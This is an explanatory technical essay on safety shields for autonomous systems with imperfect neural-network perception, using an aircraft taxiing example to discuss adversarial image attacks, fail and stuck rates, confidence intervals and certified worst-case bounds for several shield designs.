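# Testing perception shields against adaptive attackers

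## Perception shields and the attackers used to test them

A perception shield is a component that runs inside an autonomous system, such as a drone, a driverless car or a self-steering aircraft, to keep it safe when its perception is wrong. Most of these systems perceive the world through neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples to turn camera images into estimates of where things are. The networks make mistakes in poor light or on unfamiliar ground, and people can also cause mistakes on purpose. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes how image changes too slight for a person to notice can flip a network's output, and how the same method works on networks that choose actions.

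Nobody knows how to build a perception network that never errs, so engineers add a shield to limit the damage and test it by attacking it. Which of two shields ranks higher can depend on the attack the tester chose. This section explains the terms needed to understand such results, most of them through the example of an aircraft that taxis using a camera.

### From image to steering

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate cross-track error, the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the line, and heading error, the angle between its nose and the line. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of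 the line, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020).

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a similar system, in which a network of about 100 layers reduces a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 values, to those two numbers. A conventional feedback controller uses them to steer and has no other information about the runway.

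To calculate with such a system, researchers usually divide the aircraft's position into cells. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses sixteen states, one for each combination of five offsets and three headings, plus one for failure. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes the available actions as going left, right or straight.

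Suppose the aircraft is two cells left of the line, the last acceptable position, and the network outputs "one cell right". The controller proposes a left turn, which would be correct if the estimate were accurate, and the aircraft drives onto the grass. This can happen without an attacker. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists obscured centre-line markings as one cause of this hazard, in a scenario set on a wet runway at dusk.

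The observation kernel, Z(o|s), is the probability that perception reports o when the true state is s. If Z(one right | two left) is 0.02, then two images in a hundred from the left edge produce the mistake above. The kernel combines the effects of light, weather, camera and network, so the analyst doesn't need to model any of them separately.

### Where a shield can step in

The earliest place a shield can act is on the image itself. An input filter cleans, transforms or rejects sensor data before or during perception. The term here also covers detectors that only raise an alarm. On the aircraft, an input filter might smooth the picture to remove a suspicious pattern of pixels, or discard a frame and wait for the next one. It usually doesn't take the runway into account. A one-cell error in the middle of the taxiway does little harm, because the next image will probably correct it, but the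 same error at the edge can end the run. The image alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

An action shield checks the manoeuvre that the controller proposes. It uses a table of the acceptable actions for each true state. For "two cells left", the table might contain only "right". Because the system may misjudge the state and look up the wrong row, the shield also needs to know which other states are possible. Scarbro and colleagues have perception return a set of states, built to contain the true one with a chosen probability, and they allow an action only if the table accepts it for every state in the set. If the set held the two leftmost offsets, the shield would allow "right". It would block every action if the set included both edges, since one edge requires a right turn and the other a left. Scarbro and Mangal instead weight the possible states by probability, using the history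 of readings.

The designer must also decide what happens after a refusal. Scarbro and Mangal substitute a random permitted action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library for building shields that lets the user choose the response, such as always braking.

Real steering is continuous, and there a safety filter does the work of an action shield. It alters the controller's command as little as it can while satisfying a safety constraint. Write u_c for the controller's command, ŝ for the estimated state, and c for a function that is zero or positive when a command is safe. The filter then outputs

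u = the command v that minimises |v − u_c|, subject to c(ŝ, v) ≥ 0.

If the controller commands four degrees left and the constraint permits one, the aircraft steers one degree left. But the constraint is calculated from the estimate ŝ, so an attacker who shifts the estimated position by a metre also shifts the limit, unless the designer has left a margin for it.

This dependence is not limited to continuous control. In their review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) explain that a shield can ensure that a system never reaches a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

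Shields were in use before anyone built them for faulty perception. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied them to reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial, error and reward. The idea came from earlier work by Bloem and others on reactive systems, programs that respond continually to their surroundings. Their shield is computed in advance by solving a game, and it forbids any action after which the environment could force an unsafe state. A car heading for a cliff, for example, must brake long before the edge. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or correct unsafe actions after the learner chooses them, and either way it should interfere as little as possible. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, extended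 the method to systems that cannot observe their true state. Their shield tracks every state that is possible given the history, however improbable, and permits an action only if safety remains achievable from all the sets of states that could follow. Building it requires knowing which transitions can occur, but not how often. They also warned that a shield designed only to avoid bad states may block every action.

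### Describing an attacker

A tester defines an attacker by what it can change, what it knows, its budget and its goal. A claim that a shield "resists attack" means little unless the tester states all four.

Attackers differ in what they can change. An attacker with access to the aircraft's software can alter pixels after the camera has captured them, differently in every frame. One who can only paint the tarmac makes a single change, which has to work from every angle as the aircraft approaches. Fremont and colleagues at first varied the position and look of a tyre mark on their simulated runway, then dropped it because it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. That result is a poor guide to either attack, because the tyre mark was not designed to mislead the network.

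Knowing more about a system helps an attacker choose which changes to make. With full access to a network, the "white-box" setting, an attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would change the output, and alter the whole image in the most damaging direction. An attacker who knows only the network looks for a large error, which may be just the kind the shield blocks. If the attacker also knows the shield, they look for an error that it will let through, which may be quite small.

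The budget limits how much the attacker can change the input. In the usual form, given by Schott and colleagues, the attacker looks for the altered input x′ that changes the network's output most, subject to ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the largest permitted distance from the original x. The attacker's search also has a budget, measured in queries to the system, simulated runs (often called rollouts) and computing time. If a search finds nothing in a few hundred runs, a longer one may still succeed.

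That formula targets network error, which is the wrong goal for the aircraft because a wrong estimate that still leads to the right steering gains the attacker nothing. To cause failure, the attack has to make the controller and shield together steer the aircraft off the taxiway. An attacker may instead want needless blocking, where the readings are so ambiguous that the shield blocks every action and the aircraft stops on a runway that others need. Making the shield stricter helps prevent the first kind of attack but makes the second easier.

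Testers also differ in how they fit the attack to the shield. In a static test, they use fixed inputs or noise chosen without regard to the shield, for example by replaying a set of foggy images. A transferred attack is optimised against one shield or model and then reused on another. An adaptive attacker knows the shield and optimises against the whole system, including the shield.

A transferred attack can be informative, but it is easy to over-read. Let F_B(a) be the failure rate of shield B under attack a, and let a_A be the attack that does most harm to a different shield, A. Then

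F_B(a_A) ≤ max F_B(a),

where the maximum runs over every attack within the budget. The transferred attack gives a lower bound on how badly B can do. For A, if the search went well, the corresponding figure is close to the true worst case. For B the gap is unknown, and it could be large. Suppose A judges each image separately while B checks readings against the aircraft's recent path. An attack built for A may rely on isolated, wild misreadings, which B throws out. A slow drift in the estimate might defeat B, but an optimiser working on A had no reason to look for one. A table that puts the two failure rates side by side then compares A near its worst with B at some unknown distance from its own.

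### Sabotage and bad luck

In this literature, "adversarial" can also refer to the worst case under statistical uncertainty, with no saboteur involved. Testers estimate the observation kernel from labelled images, so nobody knows it exactly. If 100 images taken from the left edge never produce the reading "one cell right", the true probability of that reading could still be above zero. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for it, the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from 0 to about 3.6 per cent. Every entry in the kernel has such an interval, and an analyst can look for the most damaging kernel whose entries all lie within their intervals.

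Scarbro and Mangal use "adversarial" in this statistical sense. They search for the kernel within the intervals that makes the shielded system fail most often, and hold it fixed throughout each run. For comparison, they also use a "uniform" regime, in which they draw a kernel from the same intervals for each run. Shield designers have long reasoned similarly about the physical world. Koenighofer and colleagues model a second drone as an opponent that always tries to collide, because a guarantee that holds against such an opponent holds however the real drone behaves.

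The intervals describe how often the network errs on images like those in the sample, so they don't limit the errors that a person tampering with the camera can cause. A pixel pattern that turned "two left" into "one right" every time would raise that entry of the kernel from at most 3.6 per cent to 100 per cent. More data widens the difference, because 1,000 clean images without the misreading lower the upper limit to about 0.4 per cent but don't make the attacker any less dangerous.

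A saboteur can also watch the aircraft and change the perturbation from frame to frame, which a fixed kernel cannot do. Scarbro and Mangal considered testing with a worst case that changes at every step but decided against it. Their interval-based shields already assume that much variation, so the test would have made those shields look stronger than they look when tested with a fixed kernel.

So "robust to adversarial perception" may mean that a shield tolerates bad luck within the margin of sampling error, or that it withstands deliberate attacks. Evidence that a shield tolerates sampling error supports the claim that it withstands attacks only if everything the attacker can do to perception falls within the intervals, which I would not expect of a competent attacker.

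### Fail, stuck and safe

Scarbro and Mangal classify every simulated run as fail, stuck or safe. A run fails if the system reaches an unsafe state. It is stuck if the shield blocks every action. It is safe if neither happens before the time limit, which is 20 steps in the taxiing example. The rate for each outcome is its share of all runs.

A shield that blocks everything has a fail rate of 0, the best possible score, if the aircraft starts in a safe position. But its stuck rate is 100 per cent and the aircraft never moves.

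Less extreme cases are harder to spot, because a stuck run is over and can no longer fail. An unshielded aircraft with a 5 per cent chance of leaving the taxiway at each step would fail in about 64 per cent of 20-step runs. Suppose a "shield" with no information about danger ends the run at random, with probability 20 per cent before each step. The fail rate would drop to about 17 per cent, but the stuck rate would be 83 per cent, and fewer than one run in a hundred would finish safely. Anyone who looked only at failures would conclude that this shield prevents three accidents in four. Real shields can produce similar results. One that Scarbro and Mangal tested on the taxiing task failed in 8.5 per cent of runs and was stuck in all the rest.

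How serious a stuck run is depends on the machine. Scarbro and colleagues point out that a system that can abort or hand over to manual control may treat getting stuck as an early warning. A taxiing aircraft with a pilot aboard is such a system, but a drone in flight may have nobody to hand over to. The stuck rate also counts both justified and needless refusals. In a simulation, the tester knows the true state and can use it to check whether a blocked action was acceptable.

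Some shields are designed never to get stuck. When no action meets the limit, the pre-shield of Pranger and Könighofer, which acts before the controller chooses, permits the least risky action available, so the run continues until it fails or succeeds. Comparing its fail rate with that of a shield that stops would be misleading, because the dangerous runs count as failures or successes under the pre-shield but as stuck under the other.

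Most shields have a setting that makes them stricter or more permissive. Scarbro and Mangal's shields mostly use a threshold β, and permit an action if the probability that it is acceptable is at least β. With β at 0.50, the shield permits actions with up to a 50% chance of being unacceptable, and at 0.95 that limit falls to 5%. Pranger and Könighofer cap the risk instead, so in their notation a lower number means a stricter shield.

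An operating point is the threshold setting used to report a shield's results, and there is no neutral way to choose it. Scarbro and Mangal try nine values of β and report two operating points for each shield, one with the lowest fail rate (using the lower stuck rate to break ties) and one with the highest safe rate. The first rule favours cautious shields and the second favours permissive ones, and in their tests the ranking of the shields sometimes changes with the rule.

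When the tester chooses the threshold also matters, because an operator has to set it before any attack. Under the lowest-failure rule, the reported threshold for one shield in the taxiing test is 0.90 with sampled kernels and 0.95 with the worst-case kernel. If the operator had kept 0.90, the fail rate under the worst-case kernel would have been 33.5 per cent instead of the reported 27, although with 200 runs at each setting, chance could account for much of that gap.

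## What can be proved about a shield's worst case

An operator has no say in which attack arrives, so the most useful single figure for a shield is how often it fails under the worst attack it could meet. Let F(S, a) be the fail rate of shield S under attack a, and let A be the set of all attacks within a stated budget. The worst-case failure of S is

R(S) = max F(S, a), over every a in A.

Testers cannot try every attack in A, but they can bound R(S) from below and above. Any attack they run gives a lower bound. If one attack in A makes the shield fail in 30 per cent of runs, R(S) is at least 30 per cent. A certificate, which is a proved limit on failure for every disturbance in a stated set, gives an upper bound. If a certificate also limits failure to 60 per cent for everything in A, R(S) is between 30 and 60 per cent.

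A better search for attacks can raise the lower bound on a shield's worst-case fail rate, and a better proof can reduce the upper bound. A search that finds no stronger attack changes neither bound. If a tester tries a thousand attacks and none gets the fail rate above 5 per cent, the upper bound is still 100 per cent unless the tester also has a certificate.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes the same problem for image classifiers. Ordinary training minimises average error, and a network with a low average can still do arbitrarily badly on a particular image. Since nobody can search every possible image for the largest error, researchers search a small neighbourhood around each test image. They use a standard optimiser such as projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error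 and brings the image back within the limit ε whenever it goes past it. The largest error they find is a lower bound on the worst case, because the error may be larger on images outside the neighbourhoods or on images inside them that the optimiser missed.

With shields, chance also affects the result, because testers estimate F(S, a) from a limited number of runs. Sixty failures in 200 runs is a fail rate of 30 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is 24 to 37 per cent, so the evidence supports a lower bound nearer 24. The problem gets worse if the tester tries many attacks and reports the most damaging one, because part of its score is probably luck. Repeating that attack on fresh runs gives a fairer figure.

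### How one attack can reverse a ranking

Take two invented shields, S1 and S2. A tester builds attack a1 to defeat S1 and attack a2 to defeat S2, then runs both attacks on both shields and gets these fail rates:

| Shield | Under a1 (built for S1) | Under a2 (built for S2) | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| S2 | 20% | 45% | 45% |

Someone who ran only a1 would buy S2, which fails in 20 per cent of those runs, compared with 30 per cent for S1. If a1 and a2 are the only attacks in A, that is the wrong choice, because S2's worst case is 45 per cent and S1's is 30. Someone who ran only a2 would rank the shields correctly but overestimate the difference between their worst cases as 30 percentage points instead of 15.

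If A contains other attacks, the figures in the last column are only lower bounds, so they don't show which shield is better. An untried attack might make S1 fail half the time. To prove that S1 is better, the tester needs an upper bound for S1 that is below a lower bound for S2. S2 has already failed in 45 per cent of runs, so a certificate limiting S1's failure rate to 40 per cent would be enough, but a limit of 60 per cent would not.

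Comparing two shields using an attack built for one of them is biased against that shield, because the attack may not bring the other near its own worst case. Suppose S1 and S2 have the same worst-case performance but different weaknesses. If the tester runs only the worst attack on S1, S1 can perform as well as S2 or worse, but not better.

Tuning creates the opposite bias. If a designer adjusts a shield until it does well under an attack, and then reports its fail rate under the same attack, the result flatters the shield. Say that S1 has two settings. On setting X it fails in 30 per cent of runs under a1 and 20 per cent under some other attack, a3. On setting Y it fails in 12 per cent under a1 and 40 per cent under a3. A designer who tunes on a1 picks Y and reports 12 per cent, although the worst case on Y is 40 per cent and X would have been the safer choice. In general, for a shield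 with settings θ,

min F(S_θ, a1) ≤ min R(S_θ), with each minimum taken over θ.

The designer reports the figure on the left. It cannot exceed the worst case of the best available setting, and it may be far below the worst case of the setting the designer chose. Here θ was a switch with two positions. An input filter trained on an attack has thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, so it has many more ways to fit only that attack.

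One experiment can contain both biases. A tester might optimise an attack against S1, reuse it on S2, and set each shield's threshold using that shield's results under the attack. Reusing the attack then makes S1 look worse than S2, and tuning the thresholds makes both shields look better than they are. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

### From labelled images to a shield

A certificate covers every disturbance in a set, so there is no need to choose an attack. Scarbro and Mangal construct one for perception errors. They take as known how the aircraft moves after each action and which actions are acceptable in each true state. They don't know the observation kernel Z(o|s), so they estimate it from labelled images.

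For each true state s, they count the images n and the number k that the network read as o. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that entry of the kernel then has the endpoints

lower: BetaInv(α/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper: BetaInv(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k),

where BetaInv(q; x, y) is the value below which a fraction q of the Beta(x, y) distribution lies, and α is the permitted chance that the interval misses the truth. If k is 0 the lower endpoint is 0, and if k equals n the upper one is 1. Two misreadings in 100 images give an interval from about 0.2 to 7 per cent at the usual α of 0.05. Scarbro and Mangal prefer this interval to the narrower Wilson interval because Wilson's can miss the truth more often than its stated rate, especially for probabilities close to 0 or 1.

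The proof requires every interval to contain the true value at once. The taxiing model has 16 states and 16 readings, so it has 256 entries. If each interval had a 5 per cent chance of error, some would very likely be wrong. Scarbro and Mangal therefore divide one error allowance among all the entries. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval misses is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so if the shares add up to 5 per cent, all 256 intervals are right with probability λ of at least 95 per cent. Equal shares allow each entry an error chance of about 0.02 per cent, which makes the intervals wider. For a reading that never occurred in 100 images, the upper limit rises from 3.6 per cent to 8.8 per cent.

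Scarbro and Mangal give the intervals in their tests a significance level of 0.05. If that level applies to each of the 256 entries and not to the whole table, the union bound guarantees no joint confidence, since 256 × 0.05 is more than one.

At run time, the shield tracks beliefs. A belief lists the probability of each state given all the readings and actions so far. If the kernel is known, there is a single belief. At each step, the shield moves the probabilities according to the action, multiplies each by Z(o|s) for the new reading o, and rescales them to add up to one. If the kernel could lie anywhere within the intervals, each possible kernel leads to a different belief, and the shield has to allow for all of them.

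The exact set of beliefs soon becomes unmanageable because its corners multiply at every step. Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a simpler shape, which they call an envelope, by recording the lowest and highest probability that each state could have. Finding each limit is an optimisation problem that would be slow to solve because it contains products of unknowns and a division. They use two standard techniques to turn it into a linear program. McCormick's relaxation replaces each product with linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies, and the Charnes–Cooper transformation removes the division.

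The envelope includes every belief that could arise, which the proof requires. It also includes some that could never arise, and these can lead the shield to block a safe action. To measure the effect of this simplification, Scarbro and Mangal compared the envelope with beliefs they sampled directly on the taxiing task. The envelope's safety score for an action was about 0.05 lower on average, which matters when the pass mark is 0.95. Some of that gap may reflect real danger, because sampling can miss extreme beliefs.

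The score of an action a under a belief b is the total probability of the states in which a is acceptable. The shield calculates the lowest score over the whole envelope and admits the action only if this worst-case score reaches the threshold β.

Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states, in which the state never changes and the action in question is safe only in state 1. The current belief gives state 1 a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The network outputs either o or ō. It outputs o with probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1, and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The network now outputs o.

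The new probability of state 1 is lowest if it started at 0.4 and the reading was as weak a clue as the intervals permit:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13, or about 0.54.

It is highest if it started at 0.6 and the reading was as strong a clue as possible:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 27/31, or about 0.87.

The worst-case score is 7/13, or about 0.54, so a shield with β at 0.5 admits the action and one with β at 0.6 blocks it. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would put the probability of state 1 at about 0.73 and admit the action at either threshold. If a second o arrives, the worst-case score rises to 0.67, and the shield with β at 0.6 also admits the action.

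Suppose the second reading is ō instead. If one fixed kernel produced both readings, the probability of state 1 would be at least 0.20. The shield calculates a lower bound of 0.13 because it lets the kernel change between readings. For example, o could have probability 0.7 in state 1 at the first step and 0.9 at the second. Scarbro and Mangal build this extra caution into their interval shields, so the guarantee also covers an opponent who watches the aircraft and alters the error rates from frame to frame, as long as every rate stays within its interval.

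### From one action to a whole run

The admission rule limits the risk of a single action. To extend this limit to a whole run, Scarbro and Mangal use a set C of safe states. They assume that whenever the aircraft is in C and takes an action acceptable in its true state, it stays in C with probability at least γ. Wind or a worn actuator would make γ less than one.

Consider one step that starts inside C. The admitted action is acceptable with probability at least β, and an acceptable action keeps the aircraft in C with probability at least γ. The step therefore preserves safety with probability at least βγ. Multiplying over H steps gives

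Pr(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H.

This holds for every kernel within the intervals. Whether the real kernel is among them depends on the images that the engineers happened to collect, which is why the full theorem has two layers of probability:

Pr[ Pr(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H ] ≥ λ.

The inner probability is over runs, and the outer one is over data sets. Even if λ is 95 per cent, the engineers may have drawn one of the unlucky data sets. The bound may then be wrong for every flight, and flying more often won't average the error away.

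In the taxiing model γ is 1, because the table of acceptable actions contains only actions that cannot lead out of the safe states. With β at 0.95 and a run of 20 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.95^20, or 0.358, so the shield could fail in up to 64 per cent of runs without contradicting the theorem. The guarantee drops to 0.122 with β at 0.90 and to 0.039 with β at 0.85. If γ were 0.99 instead of 1, the guarantee with β at 0.95 would drop from 0.358 to 0.293.

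The highest fail rate that Scarbro and Mangal observed in simulation for this shield at this threshold was 34 per cent, which gives a lower bound to go with this upper one. Sampling error aside, the shield's worst case over kernels within the intervals therefore lies between about 34 and 64 per cent. The range is wide, but most tests of shields provide less, since an attack alone gives no upper bound below 100 per cent.

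The bound is loose mainly because it assumes the full risk at every step. An aircraft in the middle of the taxiway can often turn either way without harm, so the real chance of an unacceptable action there may be close to zero, yet the calculation still assumes 5 per cent. At β = 0.95 the guarantee falls below one half at the fourteenth step and below 1 per cent before the hundredth. To guarantee 90 per cent safety over 20 steps, βγ would have to be about 0.995. A designer could set β that high, but few actions would then pass when readings are ambiguous, and the aircraft would spend much of its time stuck.

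A stuck run counts as safe under the certificate, because the theorem bounds the chance of leaving the safe states and a stopped aircraft is still in them. Like the fail rate, the certificate means little unless a stuck rate is reported with it.

The theorem also applies to a model with a finite number of cells, whereas real aircraft move continuously. Scarbro and Mangal note that existing methods can bound the error from dividing a continuous space into cells, and that this bound could in principle be absorbed into γ, but they leave that work out of their paper.

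### Guarantees that rest on other assumptions

The support-based shield of Carr and colleagues has a much stronger guarantee. It ensures zero probability of reaching a bad state, however long the run. The "support" of a belief is the set of states to which the belief gives a probability above zero. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) explains why the shield can ignore how large the probabilities are. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of a system that acts without seeing its true state.) The "winning region" consists of the sets of possible states from which some strategy is certain to succeed. It doesn't depend on how large the transition probabilities are, because any chance of an unsafe path, whether one in two or one in a million, rules out certainty.

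The designer needs a complete list of the transitions that can happen, but not their probabilities. Carr and colleagues prove that if the shield only has to avoid bad states, the list may include transitions that never occur, but it must not omit any that do. If the shield also has to guarantee that the system reaches a goal, the list must be exact, because otherwise the only route to the goal could depend on a transition that never occurs. Their theorems also assume that the designer knows which readings each state can produce. For the aircraft, that means knowing every reading the network could produce from every position.

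Counting images cannot produce such a list. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a transition that never occurs in the data may still be possible, however large the sample. The same is true of readings. A common workaround is to assume that anything possible has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1 per cent and every image from a state produces the same reading, about 370 images are enough to exclude all other readings from that state at the usual confidence level. The assumption is reasonable for fog or glare, but it doesn't help against an attacker, who may produce a reading that never occurs in ordinary operation.

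A cautious designer could list every reading as possible in every state. The guarantee would then survive any attack on the camera, since no reading could rule out the true state. But no reading could rule out any other state either, so the shield would permit only actions that are safe for an aircraft steering without a camera. Even a list built from ordinary data can be too long. On the taxiing model, Scarbro and Mangal found that the winning region was empty, so there was no set of possible states from which safety was certain. Their two-state example shows why. The action is safe only in state 1, and because both readings are possible in both states, the support-based shield blocks the action however many times it receives the reading o.

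The winning region also takes a lot of computation to find, because the number of possible sets of states grows very fast. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) makes this manageable by building the shield from smaller sub-shields, which limit how large the sets can become, but the method still needs a complete list.

The conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues requires neither a list of possible readings nor a model of the kernel. It gets its set of possible states from a method called conformal prediction. In the standard procedure, the engineer sets aside labelled images that the network did not see in training, and measures how badly its output fits the true state on each. For a target of 95 per cent, the engineer then finds the level of misfit that about 95 per cent of these images stay under. At run time the set contains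 every state whose misfit is below that level. For a new image from the same source,

Pr(the true state is in the set) ≥ 95 per cent.

The guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. This condition is hard to meet for a moving aircraft, because its steering determines which images it sees next. The 95 per cent is also an average over all positions. If nine in ten calibration images came from near the centre line, the sets could include the true state 99 per cent of the time there and only 60 per cent of the time at the edges, and still average about 95 per cent. Any controller or shield that brought the aircraft to the edges more often would then lower the overall rate.

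Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge this. They would like to guarantee that each action the shield admits is probably safe, but the proof would need calibration images from the shielded aircraft, and the shield doesn't exist until the calibration is done. They suggest building a shield, collecting images with it, recalibrating and repeating, but leave the analysis of that procedure to future work. They do prove a bound for an aircraft with perfect perception. If its shield admits only actions whose calculated risk is at most r, and the aircraft starts safe and never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − r)^n. With r at 0.05 and n at 20, the bound is again 64 per cent, because the risks compound as they do in the interval method.

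The interval shield doesn't have the steering problem, because it estimates error rates separately for each position, and visiting the edge more often doesn't change the error rate there. A related weakness is that its model assumes each reading depends only on the current state and not on earlier readings, whereas errors on a real taxiway come in runs. If standing water hides the centre line, the network may misread frame after frame for the whole trip, even though its average error rate over many trips is low. After several misreadings in a row, the probability of another could be well above the interval's upper bound.

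All three shields rely on known dynamics. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues remove that assumption by estimating the probability of each transition from samples, using Clopper–Pearson intervals as before. They treat the result as a game in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from the intervals. Unlike the other three, their shield manages risk over time with a budget, which starts as the probability of failure that the operator will accept for the whole run. At each step, the shield divides the remaining budget among the possible next states. It allows an action only if, in the worst case, the expected budget that the next states need is no more than the current budget.

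For example, suppose the remaining budget is 5 per cent, and an action leads at worst with probability 0.1 to a cell from which even the best strategy fails 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise to a cell with no risk. The expected risk is 3 per cent, which is within the budget, so the shield allows the action. The initial budget bounds the risk for the whole run, and this guarantee doesn't decay with every step as (βγ)^H does. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every strategy their shield permits meets the limit and that, under mild conditions, the shield permits, or comes close to permitting, every strategy that does. In their simulations, a shield that relied on single estimates of the transition probabilities often missed its safety target when there were few samples. The interval version met the target, although each evaluation used only 15 episodes.

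Their shield reads the true state, or a simplified version of it, so it does not cover perception errors. Combining it with the interval method would take more than inserting a cautious γ, because Scarbro and Mangal also use the transition probabilities to update every belief.

### When an attacker alters the images

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against using one safety label for guarantees that are formal within an abstraction, robust within a bounded disturbance, or empirical on hardware. The interval certificate is a formal guarantee about one bounded disturbance, sampling error. An attacker who edits the camera's images can cause errors that the guarantee doesn't cover.

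In the two-state example, suppose the true state is 2, where the action is unsafe, and the attacker makes the network output o every time. The shield's intervals allow at most a 40 per cent chance of o in state 2, so each forged reading counts as evidence for state 1. Even on the most cautious calculation, each reading multiplies the odds of state 1 by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. The worst-case score rises from 0.40 to 0.54, 0.67, 0.78, 0.86 and 0.92, and passes 0.95 after the sixth reading. A shield with β at 0.95 then admits an action that is certain to be unsafe, and its caution has delayed the attacker by only a few frames.

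The theorem no longer applies here, because it assumes that the real kernel lies within the intervals. Raising λ from 95 to 99 per cent would widen the intervals slightly, but the real kernel would still be outside them. The conformal guarantee also fails, because an altered image is not exchangeable with the clean ones. The support-based shield does better in this case. It still blocks the action, because o was already on its list for state 2.

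To cover the attacker, the designer must assume that, whatever the attacker does within the budget, the kernel under attack keeps the probability of every reading o given every state s between the limits that the shield uses. If this holds at every step, given everything that has happened so far, the same proof applies, but the limits are difficult to justify.

One possibility is to limit how often the attacker can interfere. Suppose that at each step, whatever the state and the history, the attacker controls the reading with probability at most ε. An entry with limits Z⁻ and Z⁺ for ordinary images then has the limits

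(1 − ε) Z⁻ and (1 − ε) Z⁺ + ε.

With ε at 0.1, the probability of o could be as low as 0.63 in state 1 and as high as 0.46 in state 2. The first o would then give a worst-case score of 0.48 instead of 0.54. It would take eleven in a row to reach 0.95, and if the true state were 2, the chance of that would be at most 0.46^11, about 2 in 10,000. Once ε passes 23 per cent, a reading of o no longer counts in favour of state 1. The weak point is the assumption that the limit ε holds "whatever the state and the history". An attacker who can alter only a tenth of all frames can break this assumption by saving the alterations for when the aircraft is at the edge.

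Alternatively, the designer can limit how much the attacker can change each image. For many networks, verification tools can sometimes prove that no change within a distance ε of a given image will produce a particular reading. Suppose an engineer takes 100 fresh images from the left edge and proves for 90 of them that no permitted change produces "one cell right". The engineer must then count the other ten as successes for the attacker. The Clopper–Pearson interval for ten in 100 has an upper end of 17.6 per cent, which would replace the 3.6 per cent that applied when the misreading never occurred in 100 ordinary images. A shield that used limits of this kind would be certified against an attacker who stays within ε, provided that the unaltered images resemble the engineer's sample and that successive frames don't tend to be vulnerable together. It would also block more actions, perhaps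 nearly all of them if the network is easy to fool.

The engineer has to use a proof to count the vulnerable images. Attacking each of the 100 images and counting the successes gives only a lower bound, because a stronger attack might succeed on more of them. A shield built on that bound would have no certificate.

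## A comparison of five shields under one optimised perception error

Scarbro and Mangal also tested their certified shield and four others in simulation. They used random kernels from within the intervals and a kernel optimised to cause failures. They optimised that kernel against the certified shield and reused it on the others, so reusing an attack and tuning on it both bias the scores.

### Four tasks, five shields

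The error rates for the taxiing task, TaxiNet, come from real taxiing data. In CartPole, a standard control exercise, the system pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Scarbro and Mangal divided it into 82 states with 82 readings and deliberately trained a poor perception network for it. Obstacle is a grid with cells to avoid, and its 50 states produce only three different readings. Refuel is a larger grid, with 344 states and 29 readings, where the vehicle must avoid obstacles and not run out of fuel away from a refuelling station.

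Obstacle and Refuel are adapted from tasks used by Carr and colleagues. A trained controller could solve the original Refuel almost perfectly, which left a shield little to do, so Scarbro and Mangal removed the readings that revealed a crash or an empty tank. Neither grid uses camera images. Scarbro and Mangal wrote an observation function by hand and added a margin of noise to get the intervals. The worst kernel on these two tasks is therefore the worst within a range they chose, which does not reflect sampling error.

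The five shields differ mainly in how they estimate the state:

- Observation uses only the latest reading and treats every state as equally likely beforehand.
- Single-Belief keeps one belief and updates it with a single best estimate of each error rate.
- Envelope is the certified interval shield, which tracks a range for the probability of each state.
- Fwd-Sampling approximates Envelope by tracking up to 500 sampled beliefs. At each step it tries 100 sampled sets of error rates on them and keeps 500 of the results, including the extreme ones for each state. It can miss dangerous beliefs, so it has no certificate.
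- The support-based shield of Carr and colleagues tracks which states are possible and ignores how probable they are.

All but the support-based shield have a threshold β.

The shields also differ greatly in speed. On TaxiNet, Single-Belief takes about 9 microseconds per step, Fwd-Sampling 21 milliseconds and Envelope 83 milliseconds. Envelope needs 643 milliseconds on Obstacle and is impractical on CartPole and Refuel. Scarbro and Mangal could not build the support-based shield for Refuel, because it has too many sets of possible states.

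Within a task, every shield works with the same controller, a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to predict the long-run reward of each action. Its training penalised failure and rewarded surviving each step and finishing safely. Scarbro and Mangal simulated 200 runs for every combination of task, shield, threshold and type of kernel. Their tables omit results for the controller without a shield, so readers can compare the shields with each other but can't tell how much any of them helps.

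### Choosing the kernel

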